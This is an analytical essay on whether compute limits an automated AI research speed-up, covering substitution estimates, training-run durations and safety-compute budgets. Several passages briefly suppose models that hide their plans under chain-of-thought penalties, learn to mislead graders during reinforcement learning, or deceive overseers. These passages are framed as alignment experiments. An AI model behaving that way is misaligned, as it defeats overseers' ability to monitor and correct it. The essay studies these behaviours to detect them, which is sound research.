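Machine learning advances mostly by experiment, since nobody can tell by reasoning alone whether a new training method will work. People who expect fast automated research can reply that better researchers waste fewer experiments. Sceptics answer that once researchers have cut what waste they can, each discovery will still take more experiments than the last, so progress will slow unless the developer gets more chips.

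### A formula for two inputs

Economists describe work that needs two inputs with the CES production function (the letters stand for constant elasticity of substitution). In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson applies it to AI research:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the speed of progress, K is experiment compute and L is research labour, and all three equal 1 today. The weight α sets how much compute matters today. If α is 0.5, 1% more compute helps as much today as 1% more labour. The substitution parameter ρ (rho) describes how well one input can replace the other.

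If ρ is 1, enough thinking can replace experiments altogether. If ρ is 0, every doubling of labour speeds up research by the same factor, which is about 1.4 with equal weights. If ρ is below 0, research speed has a ceiling, because L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows and only the compute term remains. With equal weights and fixed compute, that ceiling is 2^(−1/ρ) times today's speed.

If ρ is −0.2 and labour rises a thousandfold, L^ρ is 0.25. Its average with the compute term of 1 is 0.63, and 0.63 to the power of −5 is about 10. The table shows the results for other values.

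| ρ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.15 | 2.9 | 6.8 | 13 | 100 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | no limit |

These figures leave out duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, a thousandfold increase in labour has the effect of only a 32-fold increase, and with ρ at −0.2, research goes about four times as fast.

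Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). If the elasticity is below 1, ρ is negative and there is a ceiling.

### The case for a strong bottleneck

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that there is a low limit on how far more thinking can replace compute. They consider whether AI could set off a "software-only singularity", in which it improves its own software faster and faster on the same chips. Earlier work by Epoch AI put the odds of this at about 50% if researchers' effort is the only input to software progress, but Erdil and Barnett think that assumption is probably wrong.

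They note that, of the kinds of software they have studied, AI has had the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress, each around threefold to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter, though compute and progress could grow together even if thinking can replace compute. They also point out that researchers have already automated much of their work with software libraries, laboratory equipment and AI coding tools, and that no explosion of progress followed.

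Erdil and Barnett take their estimate from a 2014 study of American manufacturing by Oberfield and Raval, which put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. That corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and a ceiling of about six times today's speed. Erdil and Barnett think this elasticity is low enough for a software-only singularity to fizzle out before efficiency has improved tenfold. They admit that this evidence is weak and that AI research may be unusual.

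Their point about past automation is weaker now. METR's best guess is that Anthropic doubled its pace of improvement within a year, mostly by using its own AI, which would be more than a marginal benefit. But a doubling is possible at almost every value of ρ in the table, so we can't infer the ceiling from it.

### Davidson's replies

Davidson was told that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15. He doubts we can learn much about AI research from estimates based on factories, partly because labour per unit of capital in the data typically varies only about twofold.

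With equal weights, doubling the labour multiplies output by 1.41 if ρ is 0, 1.40 if it is −0.2 and 1.38 if it is −0.4. Economists would need extremely good data to tell these values apart. But when labour rises a thousandfold, the same values give speed-ups of 32, 10 and 5.

Davidson also notes that estimates of ρ are higher over longer periods, and he takes the explanation from Charles Jones. A factory that suddenly gains workers has too few machines for them, but its managers eventually find ways of working that use more people and fewer machines. Fast-thinking AI copies might reorganise AI research in the same way, perhaps in only days or weeks.

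Factory data also measure the effect of having more workers, whereas AI copies may be smarter and faster than the people they replace. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times.

Davidson's main argument is that a ρ of −0.4 implies too low a ceiling. It would mean that trillions of superintelligent researchers, given today's chips, would make AI software progress only six times as fast as now. He finds any ceiling below ten times implausible and doubts one below 30. Such researchers could run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early, design better ones and make all their code more efficient, whereas the managers of a washing-machine factory have few comparable options.

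This is an intuition about a situation nobody has seen, so it should not count for much against someone with a different intuition. Davidson himself says a sceptic could accept a low ceiling, and he thinks that position deserves more work.

He ends up with a ρ between −0.2 and 0. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that AI companies will at some point increase effective training compute (chips multiplied by software efficiency) at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. He adds that values of ρ in his range give similar results until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. That is true on the scale of an intelligence explosion, but the difference matters over a few months. With a thousand times the labour for six months, and ignoring duplication, the copies would make five field-years of progress if ρ is −0.2 and 16 if it is 0.

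### Smaller experiments and frontier experiments

A more efficient training algorithm lets a developer run more experiments of the same kind on the same chips. Davidson therefore argues that research is limited by the number of experiments, and that AI researchers can increase that number without buying hardware.

A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest training runs are useful. Suppose an experiment must use at least 1% as much compute as the developer's biggest model took to train. When algorithms improve, developers usually train a more capable model on the same chips instead of matching the old one with less compute. Each useful experiment then still needs the same share of the developer's chips, so the number it can run stays the same.

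Davidson thinks this argument implies a slowdown that hasn't happened. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can now run far fewer experiments of nearly that size. If those experiments were the bottleneck, progress would have slowed.

His reply works less well for a single company. A developer that used to spend $1 million on a model and now spends $100 million can still run 500 experiments, each a thousandth of the model's size, for half the cost of training it. Each company may have kept running as many large experiments as before while the world's total fell.

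There is some evidence that improvements in training help large models more than small ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who found that pretraining efficiency improved 2.5-fold per year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If many improvements help only large models, researchers who test everything on small ones will miss them. An AI researcher whom Forethought interviewed gave an example from alignment. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2.

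The history of AI is also evidence against the simple form of the formula. Since 2012, the compute available for AI experiments has grown by a factor of roughly a hundred million, and labour by a factor of roughly a few thousand. If ρ were −0.4 and the two had been in balance in 2012, companies would now have so many chips per researcher that extra ones would be almost useless, but they compete fiercely for more. This problem goes away if the input is the number of near-frontier experiments, which has changed much less.

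Sceptics can also argue for a low ceiling on the speed-up even if they are wrong about ρ. If experiments have to run one after another, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up however many chips and AI copies there are. The strong form of this objection implies that other sciences should have reached a size beyond which more research effort was pointless, and none seems to have done so. A weaker form almost certainly applies to AI research, and how much it matters depends on how long the experiments take.

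### What company spending shows

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) was the first attempt to estimate σ for AI research itself. It uses figures on staff, wages, chip prices and training compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The dataset has 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

Their method estimates σ from how companies respond to prices. Chips have become much cheaper per calculation, while researchers have become more expensive. If companies can easily replace researchers with chips, they should have shifted much of their spending to chips. If they can't, they should have kept buying the two in similar proportions. For example, if compute per employee rises 2% whenever wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute, σ is 2.

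Measured this way, σ was 2.58, so labour and compute replace each other easily and there is no ceiling. Whitfill and Wu then accounted for the growing size of frontier models by replacing raw compute with the number of frontier-sized experiments a company could run. Frontier experiments had become more expensive relative to wages, but companies had still spent a growing share of their money on them. This time σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour adds nothing unless the number of experiments also grows.

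Both estimates came from the same companies and years, and Whitfill and Wu do not say which to believe. They had better data for the estimate that used raw compute. But if that estimate were right, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed the answer, and the answer changed completely.

The data have a serious gap because Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed that every company, in every year, used a third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio they took from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a later estimate by Epoch AI that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs.

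A wrong ratio would do no harm if it had stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu warn that a large change over time could make the frontier estimate badly wrong. Their assumption keeps the number of frontier experiments constant. Once the calculation also controls for training compute, only the number of staff can still vary in the compute-to-staff ratio. The estimate of −0.10 therefore reflects how hiring moved with prices and gives almost no information about experiments.

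Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with several changes and describe the results as qualitatively similar. For DeepMind alone, where the wage data are best, σ was 2.30 with raw compute and about zero with frontier experiments. But when they calculated compute prices differently, the raw-compute estimate of σ fell to 0.89, which implies a ρ of about −0.12 and a ceiling of roughly 300. The margin of error includes a σ of 1, at which there is no ceiling.

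The two have since joined Tom Cunningham of METR and six other economists on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls these findings inconclusive and suggests some better tests. A company could give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute and compare their progress, or do the same more cheaply with AI agents instead of people. The cheapest test would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. But answers about doublings would barely distinguish a ρ of 0 from one of −0.4, for the same reason that the factory data can't. A useful test would have to change labour at least a hundredfold, which is only possible with AI agents.

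### Five researchers' guesses

In March 2024, Forethought asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine a company with 900 times its usual labour, supplied by fast copies of its staff. It asked how long the company would need to make several years of ordinary progress, and what the copies could gain from running experiments at a smaller scale wherever possible.

| Researcher | Ordinary progress and the time it would take | Speed-up | Gain from smaller experiments |
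|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years in 2; 30 years in 10 | 1.5 to 3 | 5% |
| 2 | 5 years in 18 months | 3.3 | More than from removing all bugs, which was 1.5 to 2 times |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 20 | 10 times |
| 4 | 3 years in 4 months; 10 years in 3 to 4 | 2.5 to 10 | "Massively speeds things up" |
| 5 | 3 years in 1; 10 years in 1 to 2 | 3 to 10 | 15% to 20% |

With equal weights and 900 times the labour, a doubling of speed matches a ρ of about −1, and a 20-fold speed-up matches about −0.07. The estimates from five people with direct experience of the work therefore cover almost the whole range of ρ that Epoch AI and Davidson argue over. The most optimistic of the five expected a tenfold gain from smaller experiments, and the most pessimistic expected a 5% gain. Much of the wider dispute is about how much researchers can gain from smaller experiments.

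The scenario was also generous, because the company's compute kept growing at its usual rate and the chips that ran the copies were extra. If a fixed stock of chips had to cover both, the speed-ups would be smaller. The interviewers found the five through their own professional contacts and thought them most representative of people who expect fairly fast progress. All five answered before coding agents were in common use.

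### The feedback loop

These speed estimates treat the copies' abilities as fixed. If their research produces better AI, the next copies will do better research, and AI progress might keep accelerating without more people or chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls this a self-sustaining acceleration and works out when it would happen.

Its test is whether the product of three quantities is more than 1. The first is how much algorithms improve when research effort grows. Cunningham and his co-authors put this at about 1, since both have roughly tripled each year. The second is how much more capable models become when algorithms improve. They put this at about 6.5, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. The third is how much each point on the index adds to research effort. For the product to be more than 1, this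 must be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

For comparison, the economists take the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff have estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is a gain of about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. The economists think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but that the gain per point has been rising.

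Compute bottlenecks would reduce the gain per point. If experiments become the limit, smarter copies add less and less to research effort, and an acceleration that has started could stop by itself. According to OpenAI, the share of its research compute that goes to running AI coding agents grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. Companies would not move chips from experiments to thinking on that scale unless the thinking was worth it. But OpenAI did not give the starting share, so the current share may still be small.

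Other recent work leaves the question open. In a research note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill wrote that the evidence for any single bottleneck is not overwhelming, and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published in October 2026, presents a model that leaves out experiment compute, and warns that a shortage of it could prevent such an explosion.

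### How much compute alignment research needs

All these estimates are for research that makes AI more capable. Nobody has published one for alignment research, where the relative importance of thinking and compute may be quite different.

Theoretical work, such as defining what it means for a model to have an aim, needs hardly any compute beyond what it takes to run the copies. More labour can speed it up until somebody needs to test the theory on a trained model.

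Interpretability research often studies an existing model. To train a probe on a model with a trillion parameters, a researcher might record the model's activity on 5,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each. At two operations per parameter for each token, this takes 10¹⁹ operations. A chip running at 30% of its peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second would finish in about nine hours. A feature dictionary needs far more data. If it needed a billion tokens, recording the activity alone would take about 1,850 chip-hours, or 11 weeks on one chip.

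Model organisms are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave, to study the bad behaviour and test ways to detect it. Researchers usually make them by fine-tuning an existing model, which means training it a little further on a small amount of data. One of Forethought's interviewees said that fine-tuning uses quite a small fraction of companies' compute and that a shortage of talent limits it more than a shortage of chips.

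The August experiment with automated researchers provides measurements for training interventions, which try to remove bad behaviour. In its 48-hour searches, the copies did up to 240 hours of work and about 150 half-hour training runs for each behaviour. Those runs took about 75 chip-hours, or about a third of a chip for each copy. Running a copy also takes about a third of a chip, by Epoch AI's figures, so the experiments used roughly as much compute as the thinking, not counting the tests of each trained model.

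In the week-long searches on larger models, where every copy had eight chips, experiments took roughly 24 times as much compute as thinking. The ratio is rough because Epoch AI's figures describe newer chips running a different model. Even so, the chips needed for experiments would sharply reduce the number of copies a company could run. With 1% of its 2025 capacity for running models, OpenAI could support about 44,000 streams of thought. If each needed eight chips for its experiments, they would take about 350,000 chips, a fifth of OpenAI's total.

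The alignment experiments that use the most compute repeat part of a frontier model's training. Testing what happens when a model is punished for its chain of thought takes two such runs if the answer depends on the model being very capable. The table shows how much of each kind of work 10,000 chips could do in four weeks, treating all chips alike. The last row assumes that each run uses 1,000 chips for two weeks.

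| Work | Chip-hours each | Number in four weeks on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a small model, as in the August study | 0.5 | 13 million |
| A probe on a trillion-parameter model | 9 | 700,000 |
| One copy's share of a week-long search | 1,344 | 5,000 |
| Recording activity for a feature dictionary | 1,850 | 3,600 |
| A pair of large training runs | 672,000 | 10 |

A developer would need a very large number of copies to think of 13 million worthwhile fine-tuning experiments, but a handful of people could plan ten pairs of training runs.

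Differences like these affect the weight α in the formula as well as ρ. If alignment progress today depends mostly on labour, so that α is 0.25, and ρ is −0.2, a thousandfold increase in labour speeds up progress about 62 times. With the same ρ and an α of 0.75, the speedup is less than threefold. With equal weights, it was tenfold.

A company that already uses nearly all its chips to improve its models can't give that work ten times as many in a few months, but it could also speed up alignment research by moving chips from other work, enough to give alignment ten times as many. With ρ at −0.2 and equal weights, ten times the chips and a thousand times the labour would make alignment research about 60 times as fast. This assumes the company would move the chips, which it might not do in the middle of a race.

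Small experiments help with alignment only if their results carry over to the models that matter. The methods from Anthropic's August study carried over to somewhat larger models, but the method from its April study did not measurably improve a commercial model. Some fine-tuning experiments on large models seem feasible, since Claude Sonnet 5 ran more than 50 of them on an early Claude Opus 4.8, though Anthropic has not said how many chips that took.

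Another of Davidson's arguments for a mild bottleneck is less convincing for alignment than for capabilities. He points out that there are many ways to improve AI, such as better data, better software around the model or cleverer small experiments, and that developers need only one that doesn't use much compute. But a company that wants a safe model has to deal with every serious way the model could fail, including those that show up only in large training runs. Surplus copies can work on theory and probes, but to find out whether its own training teaches the model to deceive, the company will have to wait for one of those ten pairs of runs.

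## How long alignment experiments take

Each of those ten pairs of runs takes two weeks. Suppose the first pair shows that punishing a model for its chain of thought teaches it to hide its plans, and the copies respond by designing a milder penalty. To test it, they have to train another pair of models for another two weeks. A million more copies could propose more penalties and, with enough chips, test many of them side by side, but they couldn't learn anything from the second round until it ended.

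An experiment's wall-clock floor is the least calendar time it can take, however many workers are available. When each experiment depends on the result of the one before, the chain takes at least the sum of their floors.

### Why a training run takes time

A model learns in steps. In each step, the chips run the model on a batch of text, work out how to change each weight so that the model would have predicted the text slightly better, and make the change. The next step starts from the changed weights, so the chips can't begin it until the current step is finished.

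The Allen Institute for AI trained an open model with 32 billion parameters (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). The main stage of training used 5.5 trillion tokens in batches of about 8 million, or roughly 690,000 consecutive steps. It took about 44 days on up to 1,024 H100 chips, including time lost to crashes, or 5.6 seconds a step.

A developer with more chips can enlarge the batch. Each step then gives a more reliable estimate of how the weights should change, so the run needs fewer steps. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an image-recognition model that took 29 hours to train on 8 chips. With a batch 32 times as large, it took one hour on 256 chips and was just as accurate.

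This stops working once the estimate is nearly exact, because more text barely changes it. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, found that two simple formulas describe the trade-off well:

steps needed = S_min × (1 + B_crit ÷ B)

examples needed = E_min × (1 + B ÷ B_crit)

B is the batch size. S_min and E_min are the smallest numbers of steps and examples, respectively, that can reach a given level of performance. B_crit is the critical batch size, at which a run needs 2 × S_min steps and 2 × E_min examples.

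| Batch size | Steps, as a multiple of the minimum | Examples, as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the critical size | 11 | 1.1 |
| The critical size | 2 | 2 |
| 10 times the critical size | 1.1 | 11 |
| 100 times the critical size | 1.01 | 101 |

If the number of chips grows in proportion to the batch size, so that each step takes the same time, the first tenfold increase in the table makes the run 5.5 times as fast. The next makes it only 1.8 times as fast, and the last saves less than a tenth of the time.

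The critical size ranges from tens of thousands of pictures in image recognition to millions of moments of play for an AI that plays the video game Dota 2. For language models, *Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) found that it grows with the amount of training text, whatever the size of the model. A similar study it cites found that the critical size grows roughly as the amount of text to the power of 0.47. By that rule, a run on 100 times as much text can use batches about 9 times as large, but still needs at least 11 times as many steps. Both studies used models much smaller than frontier models, so the rule may not hold for them.

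Extra chips can also shorten each training step by splitting the same batch into smaller pieces, but the chips have to exchange results before the step can end. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* assumes that a message between chips takes nine microseconds. If a model has 120 layers and the chips exchange messages four times per layer, each step takes at least about four thousandths of a second. By the paper's formula, training a model with as much computation as xAI's Grok 3 would take at least about ten hours.

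No developer could get near that. Grok 3 took 90 days to train, according to Epoch AI, which implies about 110,000 H100 chips if they ran as efficiently as the Allen Institute's. Finishing in nine days would take 1.1 million chips, about two thirds of the chips Epoch AI thinks OpenAI has. The true requirement would be higher, because chips spend more of their time waiting for data when the work is split into smaller pieces.

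The length of a frontier run therefore depends mostly on how many chips the developer will commit to it. So far, developers have used extra chips to train larger models in about the same time. Epoch AI lists training times of 95 days for GPT-4, 100 for Gemini 1.0 Ultra and 89 for Llama 3.1-405B. Grok 3 used about 17 times as much computation as GPT-4. An alignment team with a small share of the company's chips is less able to shorten a run.

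### Waiting for the longest task

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the chips change the weights to make the successful behaviour more likely. The next attempts should come from the changed model, so the time each task takes adds to the minimum length of the experiment.

Larger batches help here too, up to a point. Li and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on maths problems, with eight answers to each problem. When they went from 64 to 1,024 problems per update, the model learnt equally well from each answer, as long as they also made each change to the weights larger. It therefore needed a sixteenth as many updates for the same number of answers. At 2,048 problems or more, it began to learn less from each answer.

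Long tasks are harder to speed up. *PEARL* (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to fix software bugs. The model's attempts took 82% of the total time, even though they ran on four times as many chips as the training.

*QwenGyre* (Wang, Zhou et al., 2026) trained Alibaba's models to build whole software projects from written descriptions. An attempt by a model with 122 billion parameters took 1.9 hours on average. The training method had to compare 16 attempts at each task, so it had to wait for the slowest, which took three hours on average. With Alibaba's largest model, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, 61% of tasks took at least four hours.

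The large model went through 48 updates in 75 hours. If each update had waited for a fresh set of four-hour attempts, the run would have taken 192 hours. Wang and colleagues saved time by making several updates before giving the new weights to the model that attempts the tasks, and by moving chips to training as attempts finished. Two more conventional ways of sharing the same number of chips took 91 and 135 hours.

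Other developers update the model in the middle of a task. *K2-Horizon* (2026) and *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) describe systems that pause a long attempt, load the new weights and let the attempt continue. Updates then don't have to wait for every task to finish, but the model learns partly from what its older versions did.

If those versions are too old, training can collapse. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent's attempt to reproduce that finding, along with a correction that prevents the collapse. The project took ten days and had five stages, each of which had to pass a check. After three sessions, the agent still hadn't found out why training took 958 seconds per step. Another session, with closer guidance, cut this to 180 seconds. Automated researchers may therefore shorten many runs by fixing inefficient code, but they can fix each inefficiency only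 once.

### Current durations

Studies of a model's internal activity should have short minimum run times, because the weights don't change and the researcher can split the conversations among as many chips as are available. The nine chip-hours needed to record the data for a probe on a trillion-parameter model would take about five minutes on 100 chips.

Some interpretability methods also involve training. In the LessWrong post *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, a researcher describes a project on parameter decomposition, which tries to split a model's weights into parts that people can understand. The team repeatedly trained toy models with many different settings, studied graphs of the results and changed the method. The researcher estimated that better software for AI agents could by itself make this work three to five times as fast as a year earlier.

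Two months later, the researcher lowered that estimate to 1.5 to 2 times. The team had switched to real models, and batches of runs that once took less than an hour now took more than three. The results were also harder to interpret, so the team had to think more carefully about which version to try next. More chips might have shortened the runs but would not have made the results clearer. Both figures are one person's guesses about one project, but they suggest that estimates based on toy models can overstate how much AI agents will speed up research on real ones.

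Reinforcement learning takes hours even on small models. *PreSO* (2026) reports about four and a half hours for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and just under nine for one with 8 billion. Ettinger and colleagues report times for the later stages of training their 32-billion-parameter model. They fine-tuned it on example answers with four different settings in parallel, which took 36 hours, then spent about 12 hours evaluating and merging the results. Reinforcement learning took about five days, at least one of which they lost to technical faults. They later continued it for another 21 days.

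The whole process took 56 days, although the team had already worked out its methods on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer.

| Experiment | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a small model against one bad behaviour | 30 minutes | Chen and colleagues |
| One round of parameter decomposition on real models | More than 3 hours | *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* |
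| Reinforcement learning, 8 billion parameters | 9 hours | *PreSO* |
| Fine-tuning, 32 billion parameters | 36 hours, plus 12 for evaluation and merging | Ettinger and colleagues |
| 48 reinforcement learning updates, 2.4 trillion parameters | 75 hours | Wang and colleagues |
| Reinforcement learning, 32 billion parameters | 5 days, then 21 more | Ettinger and colleagues |
| Pretraining, 32 billion parameters | 47 days | Ettinger and colleagues |
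| Pretraining, leading models of 2023 to early 2025 | 89 to 100 days | Epoch AI |

These are the times developers took with the chips they had, so the shortest possible times are lower. Future runs could also take longer. Epoch AI estimates that training times for frontier language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expects them to stop growing at around nine months, probably in 2027, because by then a developer would do better to wait for improved chips and algorithms. A nine-month run would not fit in a six-month window.

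An evaluation on long tasks takes at least as long as its slowest attempt. Testing on Wang and colleagues' software projects would take from two to more than four hours, even if every attempt ran at the same time. Tests of automated researchers take longer. The agents in the Princeton-led study had six days for each paper. Testing whether a copy stays honest through a month of its own work takes a month.

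### Rounds in a six-month window

The table shows how many successive rounds fit into 180 days if each starts as soon as the last one ends. It also shows how many a person could do working five days a week, with four half-hour rounds or one day-long round per working day. For longer runs, the person takes a day to prepare each run and another to study the results.

| Length of a run | Rounds by copies that never stop | Rounds by one person |
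|---|---|---|
| Half an hour | 8,640 | About 500 |
| One day | 180 | About 130 |
| Two weeks | 12 | 11 |
| Three months | 2 | Just under 2 |

The copies complete about 17 times as many half-hour rounds as the person, but they gain almost nothing on runs of two weeks or more. If a copy needs ten minutes to study each result and set up the next run, the number of half-hour rounds falls to 6,480, while the number of two-week rounds doesn't change.

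Copies can still run more experiments in each round if they have enough chips. Suppose a new training method involves 15 choices between two options, and the best option for each choice depends on the earlier ones. Testing one choice at a time in two-week runs takes 30 weeks, which is longer than the few months available, however many copies analyse the results.

### Questions that may need long runs

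Some alignment questions concern the whole course of training, such as whether stories about deceitful AI in the pretraining text make a model more likely to deceive people. The most direct test is to train a model from the start without the stories and compare it with one trained on them. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) combined many pretraining experiments in a single run of a one-billion-parameter model, which took 15 days on eight H100 chips. This reduces the compute needed for each experiment, but the results still arrive only at the end of the run. It also works only if the experiments don't interfere with one another, which would be hard to ensure if each removed a large part of the text.

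Developers also need to know whether good behaviour survives further training. A model may be honest after fine-tuning, then learn to mislead its graders during weeks of reinforcement learning on difficult tasks. A three-day test might show no change because the model has not yet found a trick that earns more reward. The developer may have to complete a full 26-day training run to be sure of its effect.

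Behaviour may also change slowly once a model is in use. An agent that keeps a memory for months may drift from its instructions, and users may find ways to exploit it that nobody thought to test. Copies could play the users and get through months of conversation in days, but the result would depend on how closely the copies resemble real users.

Rare failures are easier to find quickly. If a model does something dangerous once in ten million conversations, a developer with enough chips can run all ten million at the same time.

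### Ways round the floor

The simplest way to save time is to use smaller models. The Allen Institute's researchers made many of their pretraining decisions with models of at most one billion parameters. Models that small often do no better than chance on maths and coding tests, so the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to the correct answer, which can rise even while the model gets every answer wrong. An alignment researcher could similarly measure how likely a model is to write a lie, even if it never writes one.

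A substitute like this is useful only if it predicts how large models behave. Ettinger and colleagues checked theirs against 25 models of different sizes from an earlier project and 70 models that other organisations had released. An alignment team would need a similar collection of large models that differ in how well they behave, and someone would have to train them first.

Researchers can avoid repeating the early part of a run by branching from a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model partway through training. If a question concerns only the last tenth of a 90-day run, they can start several versions from the day-81 checkpoint and have an answer in nine days. The window then has room for 20 rounds instead of two. The Allen Institute did something similar when it trained two versions of its model on specially selected text after the main stage of pretraining, then merged them. That took about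 a day and a half, including the evaluations. Because every branch has the same early training, the method can't show whether something the model learnt in the first weeks caused a problem. It also requires saved checkpoints, which outside researchers can use only if the developer shares them.

Early stopping saves more compute than time. If 100 runs start together and researchers stop 90 of them a tenth of the way through, the experiment uses as much compute as 19 full runs instead of 100, but the remaining ten take as long as before. Researchers save time only if the early results are enough to answer the question. *Train Once, Answer All* followed the training schedule of a longer run for 90,000 steps, then lowered the learning rate to zero over the last 10,000, which produced a finished model from much less text. However, stopping early can miss behaviour that appears only late in training.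 Deception may be one example, since a model has to be fairly capable to deceive well.

The copies could save time by running every branch at once, but this takes more chips. In the example with 15 choices, they could test three choices at a time by running all eight combinations side by side. They would then need five rounds, or 10 weeks instead of 30. If each run used 1,000 chips, they would need 8,000 at a time. Testing five choices at a time would take six weeks and 32,000 chips. Testing all 15 together would take two weeks and almost 33 million chips, far more than any developer has. The copies would also need to know the options in advance, but in research the result of one experiment often suggests an option that nobody had considered.

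A developer could also start long runs before the window opens. It could pretrain several models on different selections of text and save checkpoints along the way, so that the copies have something to study on the first day. These runs would use chips at a time when the company may want all of them for its next product. The people who start the runs would also have to guess, without the copies' help, which questions will matter and when the window will open. If they start too early, the models may be too weak to show the behaviour the copies need to study. Starting too late is less of a problem, because the copies could still use checkpoints from unfinished runs.

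Better algorithms can shorten training runs. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, a developer can train an equally capable AI system in half the time. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, uses a simple model of a software-only singularity to calculate how long AI progress in the model takes to become infinitely fast. With typical settings, this takes 5 months if every improvement takes effect immediately. If developers have to train each new AI system from scratch, it takes 16 months when the first runs last 100 days and 10 months when they last 30 days.

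By this reasoning, long training runs delay dangerous systems as well as alignment experiments, and could lengthen the window. But developers don't always have to pretrain a model again to improve it. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, three days of reinforcement learning raised Alibaba's largest model from 52.5% to 58.5% on a test of building software. A developer could keep making its models more capable this way, a few days at a time, while the copies waited three months to learn how a change in the pretraining text had affected a model's honesty.

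## How much compute safety research receives

Those few days of reinforcement learning use the same chips the copies need for their experiments. A developer chooses how many chips each kind of work gets, and every estimate of how fast alignment research could go depends on that choice.

During the window, an AI company needs chips to run finished models for customers and to train its next model. Capability researchers need them to test ideas for improving that model, and safety researchers need them for probes, fine-tuning and paired training runs. Automated researchers of both kinds also use chips just to think. OpenAI hoped to have an automated research "intern" running on hundreds of thousands of chips by September 2026. Epoch AI reports that the company committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

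The chips can mostly move from one use to another. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) quotes a filing in which Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool", divided among paying customers, model development, research and internal needs. Anthropic adds that demand has historically exceeded supply, so a chip used to train a probe is usually one that somebody else in the company wanted.

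### OpenAI's promise of 20%

OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years. Because that amount is fixed, its share of the company's total compute falls as the company adds chips. If a developer's stock of chips triples every year, 20% of its 2023 stock is less than 1% of what it owns three years later.

The pledge also didn't specify how the compute would be spread over the four years. According to one of Fortune's sources, nobody ever told the team whether it would get 20% each year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*).

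In practice the Superalignment team's chips came out of OpenAI's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra capacity between budget meetings, but OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests, even though its usage never came close to 20%. One source said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for compute and that the research was getting harder to do. OpenAI then disbanded the team, which had about 25 people left.

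Five of Kahn's sources said the team's compute shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then stopped working at the company, but another said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. All of them spoke anonymously and OpenAI did not respond to the story, so this is one side's account, though Leike's public posts support it. Several sources thought Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over chips, and a safety team that depends on one executive's influence can lose its share of compute in the next quarterly budget.

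### What developers report now

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports a more recent estimate published by Anthropic, that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July and AI-driven research and development used about 12%.

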